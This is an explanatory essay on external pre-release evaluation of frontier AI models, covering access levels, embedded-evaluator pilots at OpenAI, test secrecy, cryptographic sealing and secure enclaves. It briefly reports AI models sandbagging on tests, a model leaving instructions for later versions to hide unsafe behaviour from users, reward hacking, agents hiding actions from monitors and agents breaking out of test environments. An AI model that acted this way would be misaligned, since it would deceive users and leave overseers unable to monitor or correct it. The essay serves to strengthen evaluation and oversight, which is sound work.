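Four days is a realistic estimate of how long an outside evaluator will get with an unreleased model. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They found that outsiders still usually get days rather than weeks, although some recent evaluations lasted longer. Longer tests require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release.

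Several evaluators have adopted a standard of twenty business days, which would suit the example gate well. The runs would take one week, and tuning, checking and repeats would take the other three. The twenty days should start when the evaluator has working access to the final version, because otherwise a developer could shorten the test by delivering the model late.

### Three levels of access

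Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each combines a degree of access to the model with an amount of information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
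| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator has full access to the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

"Black-box" describes only how the evaluator reaches the model, which can be any version. Charnock and colleagues count queries to a version without refusals or filters as black-box access. An evaluator at AL1 could therefore run the example gate's mock network and would easily detect a model that completes it in 60% of attempts. Low scores are harder to interpret at AL1, because an evaluator who sees 100 failures may have little idea whether somebody else could have got 25 successes.

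At AL2 the evaluator can see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose an attack depends on one command and the model chooses a wrong one in all 14 runs. If the log-probabilities show that the right command had a 10% chance each time, 14 runs could easily have missed a real ability. If they show a chance of one in a million, the model would probably fail in many more runs too. Log-probabilities are most useful when success depends on a single choice. They are less informative about a 32-step attack, because the model still has to complete the other steps.

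The extra information at AL2 probably matters more to the example gate than the log-probabilities do. If the developer discloses its own scores and methods, the evaluator can copy a better set of tools or question a suspicious gap between the developer's results and its own. Outsiders can also find blind spots in the developer's tests.

AL3 adds access to activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a text) and gradients (which show how a small change to the model would alter its output). It also allows fine-tuning, or further training, which is the most useful of the three for a gate. Suppose a model succeeds on the mock network in 5% of attempts and often mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The evaluator trains it briefly on successful attacks from the practice network and repeats the test. If the score rises to 40%, the model may have been holding back, or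 the original instructions may not have suited it.

The jump could also mean that the training taught the model something new. The evaluator can check this by giving the same training to an older model known to lack the ability. If the older model improves just as much, the training is the more likely cause.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 access when a release decision depends on the result, as it does for every gate. For the example gate, some verdicts need less. A model that completes the network in 60% of attempts should stay unreleased whatever the evaluator finds inside it, so AL1 access to a version with safeguards turned off is enough to stop a release. Clearing a model requires more access because the evaluator has to explain why it scored low.

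The example gate therefore needs at least AL2 access for a pass, with a right to fine-tune the model under AL3 whenever a low score looks suspicious. However, a model that underperforms without leaving any sign of it would never trigger the fine-tuning. A designer who considers that likely should require AL3 for every release.

The rules should list each item of access instead of relying on labels such as "white-box access". Charnock and colleagues describe white-box access in terms of activations, gradients and fine-tuning, and treat training data separately, as information. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same term to include the model's weights, architecture, training data and development documents. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A developer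 and an evaluator could sign a contract for "white-box access" and then disagree about whether it covers the weights.

### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, which are trade secrets. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a model with its safeguards turned off to attack a real company.

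Hurel and colleagues tried to make these worries comparable in a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They wrote it after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The report's matrix pairs six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, with seven categories of risk, and gives each combination an indicative severity.

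The table below applies the seven categories to the example gate. The illustrations and the matching controls are simple ones that fit this case.

| Risk in RUSI's matrix | How it could arise in the example gate | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody copies the weights | The weights stay on the developer's computers |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on the recorded outputs | Most records stay on the developer's systems |
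| Model manipulation | Somebody with fine-tuning rights alters the model that customers will use | The evaluator works on a separate copy |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | The evaluator's notes show others how to defeat the filters | Only named people can read the notes |
| Accidental exposure | A faulty setting connects the mock network to the internet | A second party checks the environment |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses an evaluator's password to reach the safeguards-off version | The developer logs every connection and accepts only approved devices |
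| Access persistence | An evaluator's account still works after the test | Accounts expire automatically |

RUSI's proposed controls follow ordinary security principles. People get only the access their task requires, that access ends on a set date, and everyone plans for an intruder eventually getting in. Hurel and colleagues sort the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is useful for a gate because otherwise each side will blame the other after a leak.

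The security risk looks manageable for the example gate. The evaluator needs the model with its safeguards off, the version a criminal would most want, but has little need for the weights, which a rival would most want. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators use some grey-box and white-box methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay with the developer. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, might allow more access but are still cumbersome at this scale.

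There is little evidence about how often evaluators cause harm. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, though they also argue for more access. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge a gap between publicly identified risks and merely possible ones, so their severity ratings rest partly on expert opinion. The best-documented failures are the break-outs of July 2026, which count as accidental exposure. This suggests putting more effort into closing test environments than into guarding against theft by evaluators.

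Outside evaluators can do useful work under strict physical security. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

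### What European rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Appropriate access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not specify what any of these involves.

Charnock and colleagues match the three phrases to their own levels: AL1 is best practice, AL2 is the state of the art and AL3 is more innovative. They add that the standards may change. Their reading has no legal force, but it shows how weak a requirement "appropriate" is. A developer that gave every evaluator AL1 could say it had followed best practice, although AL1 is too weak to clear a model under the example gate. The designer of a gate with legal backing could replace "appropriate" with the six items in the first table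 and specify the number of queries and days.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Its 2026 draft regulation on these evaluations covers access to a model's weights. An evaluator with the weights could remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and run it as often as its computers allowed, without asking the developer for anything more. It would also hold the developer's most valuable asset. RUSI's matrix is of limited help here because Hurel and colleagues excluded access by government regulators from their study.

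The Commission can use this power to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The Act does not require such an evaluation before every release, so a gate that relied on this power would not guarantee access to a model before its release.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems and can follow a model for months. Apollo Research argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

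It gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before a release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every use. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

Apollo's first two reasons matter less for the example gate, which controls only releases. An embedded evaluator could discover that a developer monitors its agents badly, but the gate has no rule about monitoring. Both reasons still show how much a release gate leaves uncovered, because a model it blocks can still break out of the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's unreleased agents did in July.

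An evaluator who has followed a model through training can compare its behaviour in formal tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, and can see when that behaviour changed. An outsider who sees only the final version has no earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for its later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo and OpenAI had earlier found that, as training with rewards went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users had asked for.

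Some developers had already let outsiders see more than the final version of a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved what it could disclose. It assessed whole companies and planned to repeat the assessment at intervals, whether or not a release was due.

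### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The companies described this access as "employee-like" or "employee-level", which is vague because employees' access depends on their role.

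The access that Anthropic has since announced for a METR team comes close to the pledge, at least as described. It excludes the model's architecture, but that would matter little for the example gate, because an evaluator can measure a completion rate without knowing the architecture.

METR's study of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is weaker evidence that the company has kept its pledge, because METR began the study before the pledge. But it does show that deep access does not always lead to full disclosure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which readers would need to judge how serious the finding is.

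On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and reads this as a possible retreat from it. He also thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for making the agreements voluntarily.

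### OpenAI's four agreements

Reinforcement learning, which matters to two of the agreements, is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Relevant code and data, records of reinforcement learning with reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models |
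| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, records of training and tests, and records from the monitoring system |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
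| Goodfire | How training runs go wrong and how to correct them | The internals of models |

All four pilots concern alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and the safeguards around the model. None sets a capability threshold for release. An assessor might find that a model deceives its developers, but the agreements don't specify how often this would have to happen before OpenAI held the model back. The pilots are relevant to the example gate because its evaluator would have to negotiate many of the same terms.

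**Scope and duration.** Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News adds that OpenAI limits their access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one selected training run. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December, and the two sides intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.

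Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, though an outsider who has not seen a document will find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

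**Staff approval.** OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. For a gate, though, the developer should have to explain any rejection to a third party, because otherwise it could exclude the team's most capable critic.

Apollo's team may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although the team can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that the parties must also keep a record of formal conversations. An engineer who knows the company will see the record may be less willing to mention a test that went badly.

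Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and another on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

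Transluce controls the text of its own report, subject to similar redactions, and can disclose whether the redactions seriously affected its conclusions. A stricter limit bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including unreleased models, which are the ones a gate is meant to assess. Transluce will give the full version of the report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

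These terms improve on the summer's exercise in one respect, which is the right to describe the gaps left by redactions. In the summer, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Describing the gaps does not restore the missing evidence, but it lets readers know that the report is incomplete.

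Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and a workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

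Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redaction first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governing body. A gate would need a final escalation step outside the company, because disputes over access are most likely when a release is near and commercial pressure is greatest.

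### The dispute over how much access is enough

Critics objected within days. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. She considers this access important because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce partly agrees, since it warned in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

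OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

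Both descriptions can be true. Raw reasoning, intermediate versions and records of rewards go well beyond what a typical evaluator gets before a release, and for the example gate they would be more useful than a Slack account. But Altman had promised something like an employee's access, and an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without prior approval. The pilots fall short of that promise. How useful they are as evaluations depends on what each one is trying to establish.

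In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole scope of the assessment as part of the training of one model. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend. Infobae cites a memo in which Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

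Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He wrote that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

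Still, verifying Apollo's four claims requires extensive access. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and no amount of data from a single training run can establish that. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, at least this claim will remain unsettled however well Apollo does its work.

An evaluator for the example gate could face the same problem a week before a release, with less time to argue. The gate's rules can settle much of it in advance by listing what the developer must supply and treating anything missing as a reason for doubt. If the developer withholds the safeguards-off version or allows only ten runs, the verdict is "cannot rule out" and the model stays unreleased. The developer may still have a sound security reason for refusing, but refusing delays its own product, which gives it a motive to find a safer way to grant access.

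## Keeping the test secret while letting others check the result

The developer wants to protect its model, and the evaluator wants to keep its test secret from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this conflict a mutual privacy problem. In the example gate, the evaluator's secrets are the layout of the mock network, the flaws that let an intruder through it and the program that scores each run. A low score is poor evidence about how the model would do on other networks if the developer knows these secrets, but nobody else can tell whether the score is right if only the evaluator knows them.

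### Why the developer should not see the test

Test material can end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. This often happens by accident, because developers train on text from much of the internet. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of it. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that even training on a test's format can raise scores.

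Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, so contamination helps them, but a high score on a gate stops the release. A model that had memorised the route through the mock network would complete it in most runs, even if it could not break into any other network, and the gate would raise a false alarm. The developer could also blame memorisation for a high score that reflected real capability.

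Tuning a model to a known test is more dangerous because it can hide a dangerous skill. A developer that knew the mock network could train the model to give up whenever it met those machines. The score might fall to 5% while the model remained just as able to attack real companies. This can also happen unintentionally. If the safety team uses the known test to check whether it has removed a dangerous skill, and keeps whichever changes lower the score, the model may lose the skill only on that test.

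Some test material is also hazardous. A rubric for grading a plan to produce a virus has to describe what a working plan contains, so it would help the people the gate is meant to stop. A mock network with old, well-known flaws reveals little, but one that copies unrepaired flaws in real companies' software would show readers how to attack those companies. The evaluator has to keep such items from the public as well as the developer, possibly long after the test is retired.

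### What secrecy costs

Suppose a bug in the scoring program counts some failed intrusions as successes. The model scores 30%, and the gate stops it. A developer that sees only the score cannot find the bug. If the bug instead missed real successes, the gate might pass a dangerous model, and the developer would have no reason to complain. Keeping the test secret therefore makes errors in the developer's favour more likely to go unnoticed than errors against it.

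Careful designers make mistakes too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics benchmark. The benchmark had earlier caused a dispute about who owned the test.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. In December, OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch disclosed the partnership shortly before the o3 announcement, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of them. This became widely known only in January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors complained on the LessWrong forum that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

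Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the statements and solutions, except that it would get only the statements for a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

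Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as a partner. The contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many did not know. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The holdout set was still unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. The Decoder reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set. Epoch said in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

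In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own even the holdout statements. He argued that a proper test would use problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection is sound, because a developer that has the questions can work out the answers or train on similar questions.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also withheld more material from OpenAI in Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, keeping back both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems.

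The owner of a test can control who sees it and who may check it. An outside mathematician who doubted o3's score would have needed OpenAI's permission to read the problems. Rival developers had to accept scores on a test that one competitor had largely seen. For a gate, the independent designer or a public body should own every item, and no developer should see an item that counts towards a verdict. If a developer helps pay for the test, the contract should give it no rights over the items, and the designer should publish those terms before any model takes the test.

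### Publishing the rules and a few samples

FrontierMath's current version shows how much a designer can publish while keeping most of the problems secret. Epoch has released 12 of the 338 problems, along with the code, the full instructions to the model and the scoring rule. Readers can see that a model may use up to a million tokens on a problem and has to submit an answer after 660,000. They can also read records of models' attempts at the public problems.

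For the example gate, the designer would publish the number of machines, the intruder's starting point, the defences, the tools, the token budget and the scoring rule. The designer would also release a complete practice network, but keep the layout and flaws of the scored networks secret. Security experts could then object that the test has no defenders or starts the model inside the network, since they wouldn't need to know the attack route to raise either objection. The developer could use the practice network to find faulty tools before the scored runs. But outsiders still could not tell whether the hidden networks matched the published description.

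Some tests need less secrecy because nobody has the answers yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, and a computer checks each proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the four other systems scored zero. Contamination can still matter, because a solution may draw on published work that the model has seen. A cyber version could ask a model to find unknown flaws in current software, but each flaw it found would be a new hazard, which the evaluator would have to keep secret until the software's maker fixed it.

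### Comparing known and held-out items

If a developer has seen only part of a test, evaluators can compare the model's scores on the known and held-out items. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Part of FrontierMath | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
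| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on the problems OpenAI knew, as it would if OpenAI had trained on them, but on Tier 4 it did worse on the problems OpenAI knew. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems solved by an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, were held out, so that model also showed no sign of having benefited from OpenAI's access to problems.

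These comparisons can detect only large effects. With 53 held-out problems, the gap on Tiers 1–3 would have had to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. On Tier 4, even a gap of 30 points could be due to chance because the samples are so small (7 successes in 28 and 11 in 20). A designer who wants to detect tuning needs a larger held-out portion.

In the example gate, suppose the developer knows one network but has never seen a second. Models trained before the developer saw the known network complete both about equally often. The new model completes the known network in 8 of 100 runs and the hidden one in 25 of 100. Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap this large, and its direction suggests that training suppressed the ability only on the known network. If the scores were reversed, memorisation would be a more likely explanation.

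The result on the hidden network should decide the verdict in both cases. The 100-run gate allows at most 13 successes, so 25 would stop the release and 8 would allow it. The older models' scores help show whether the hidden network is simply easier. Even with those scores, one pair of networks is weak evidence, because the new model may have gained a skill that only one of the two requires. A designer with several networks should choose at random which ones to disclose.

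### Sealing the test with a fingerprint

An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to prove, without publishing a test, that it did not change the test after seeing the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make another file with the same fingerprint.

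For the example gate, the procedure would be:

1. Before the developer delivers the model, the evaluator saves the mock network, the cutoff and the scoring program as separate files.
2. It adds a long random string to each file. Otherwise, if the cutoff were secret, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all the percentages from 1 to 100 and see which one matched.
3. It publishes the fingerprints with a date.
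4. If a dispute arises, it shows the relevant file to an authorised reviewer, who recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches the published one.

Giving the scoring program and the network separate fingerprints lets a reviewer check the program without seeing the network. After retiring a harmless network, the designer can publish its file so that anyone can check it.

The fingerprint does not prove that the test is good or that the evaluator ran the model on the sealed network. A dishonest evaluator could also seal several versions of the test and later open the most convenient one, which a public register would prevent by accepting only one sealed set for each model's test.

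### A third body to hear challenges

A developer can contest some faults using only the published rules, such as a token budget that no criminal could afford. But if it suspects a bug in the scoring program or a broken tool, someone has to examine the hidden files and the run records. An organization independent of the developer and the evaluator could hold copies and do this.

Suppose the gate stops a model that succeeded in 30 of 100 runs, and the developer claims the scoring program is faulty. The body's reviewers find that a bug affected 12 of the 30 successes. The evaluator repairs the program and repeats those 12 runs. Even if all 12 fail, 18 successes remain, more than the 13 allowed, so the model stays unreleased. The developer learns that its complaint was partly right and why the verdict stands, without learning the route through the network.

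The body should limit the number of challenges and keep its answers general, because a developer that could ask enough precise questions would eventually reconstruct the test. It should also review some passes on its own initiative, since a developer has no reason to challenge a mistake that let its model pass.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar safeguards for audits of AI companies. It says auditors should protect their criteria against gaming and let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would be modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Such a body could also hear challenges to secret tests. But each extra copy of a test makes a leak more likely, and a body that held every developer's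 tests would be an attractive target for thieves.

### Secure enclaves

Even a well-kept test can leak while the evaluator is using it. When an evaluator queries a model on the developer's computers, those computers receive every prompt in readable form. In the example gate, they also receive whatever the model reads on the mock network. The developer can promise not to keep logs, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, until recently, the alternative was for the developer to hand over its model's weights.

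A secure enclave lets the test and the model meet without either side seeing the other's secrets. This protected part of a computer encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test in an enclave has five steps:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
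3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test, both in encrypted form.
4. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave runs it and releases only the agreed results.
5. The enclave shuts down and destroys its encryption key.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. The pilot used PySyft, software written by the nonprofit OpenMined. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

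The pilot's technical report gives no scores. It puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure is from the chip's manufacturer. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, measured the overhead on a much larger model, GLM-5.1, using eight chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when a tool was also recording its internal activations. In another set-up, the slowdowns were 11.1% and 38.3%. Most of the larger slowdown arose because the tool makes the processor and the graphics chip exchange many more messages, which the enclave has to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so an independent repeat would be useful.

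At these rates, computing cost is not a major obstacle for the example gate. If 100 runs cost about $43,000, a 7% slowdown would add about $3,000 and a 38% slowdown about $16,000.

Staff time is a bigger problem. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Even with everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds went on transferring files and computing. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at the same time.

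The pilot also required more trust in Google than the design is supposed to require. Under the design, a developer can hide some of its code if the hidden part uses only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google's code depended on proprietary functions that the team found too difficult to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google owned the model, supplied the computer and ran the service that verified the enclave. An evaluator for a gate should at least insist on a computer and a verification service that the developer does not control.

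Testing a model in the enclave would be harder with a mock network than with a list of prompts. The largest models need many chips, and the mock network would have to run inside the enclave or exchange messages with it without exposing either side's secrets.

An enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights, which would help the evaluator confirm that the developer later released the tested version. But under the example gate, the evaluator tests a model with its safeguards off. If the developer removed the refusals by further training, the tested model's weights will differ from the released model's, and the fingerprints will not match. The developer would still have to show how it made one model from the other.

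### Classified tests and verdicts without evidence

A question that separates real knowledge of nuclear weapons from guesswork may contain classified facts, and so may its correct answer. In biology, much of the dangerous knowledge is scattered through public papers, but an answer key that collects and corrects it can be more hazardous than any one of them. Governments are best placed to build tests from classified material.

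For such a test too, either the developer exposes its weights by installing the model on a government computer, or the government exposes its questions by bringing them to the developer's. Isaac and colleagues expect enclaves to be particularly useful for government evaluations, but the prompts in their pilot were confidential rather than classified. A government would have to decide whether a commercial chip protects state secrets well enough.

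A developer could challenge a classified verdict through an employee with security clearance. The employee could examine the evidence and tell the company whether an appeal was worthwhile, but might not be allowed to explain why. A government might also want to hold back a foreign company's model or keep a useful domestic one available, and secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect. At least one reviewer with clearance should therefore come from outside the agency that built the test.

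The public can still learn a lot from a verdict when the evidence is kept secret. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. For the example gate, the evaluator could announce that a named version of the model succeeded in 25 of 100 runs on a hidden network, that the limit was 13 and that the model would stay unreleased. It could also publish the test's fingerprint, the names of the reviewers who checked the records, the outcome of any challenge and a general description of what it withheld.

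Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. In a capability gate, a full report that included test items would reveal the test to the developer. The developer should therefore receive the findings and the reasons for them, and only the regulator and the reviewers should receive the items.

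Each verdict also gives the developer a little information about the test. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Trask and colleagues, found that one developer had tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. In a gate, a developer would look for the variant with the lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 20% passes the 100-run test 4.7% of the time. If a developer submitted 27 such variants and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 73%. Whoever runs the gate should therefore limit the number of submissions and publish how many the developer has made.

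For a test of nuclear capabilities, even the score may be too sensitive to publish, because an attacker could use it to choose which model to steal. The agency might then announce only "pass", "stop" or "cannot rule out". It could still publish how some older models and human specialists had done on the same test. If a weak model from 2023 scored as well as the specialists, readers would know that something was wrong without seeing the questions. Even if the results came out in the expected order, the cutoff could still be in the wrong place, and only people with clearance could check it.

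## Who pays, appoints and employs the designers

When a test stays secret, outsiders have to trust the people who hold it. Those people need salaries, computers and access to unreleased models, and the developer under test can often supply all three. This dependence can affect a verdict even without bribery. In the example gate, the evaluator decides whether a run that breaks down counts, and the experts who set the 20% cutoff gave answers ranging from 10% to 40%. Someone who doesn't want to upset the developer can make each of these choices leniently and still sincerely believe the result.

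*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgment and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. It adds two practical conditions, that the evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that their organisation lasts long enough to keep doing so.

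### How designers and evaluators lose their independence

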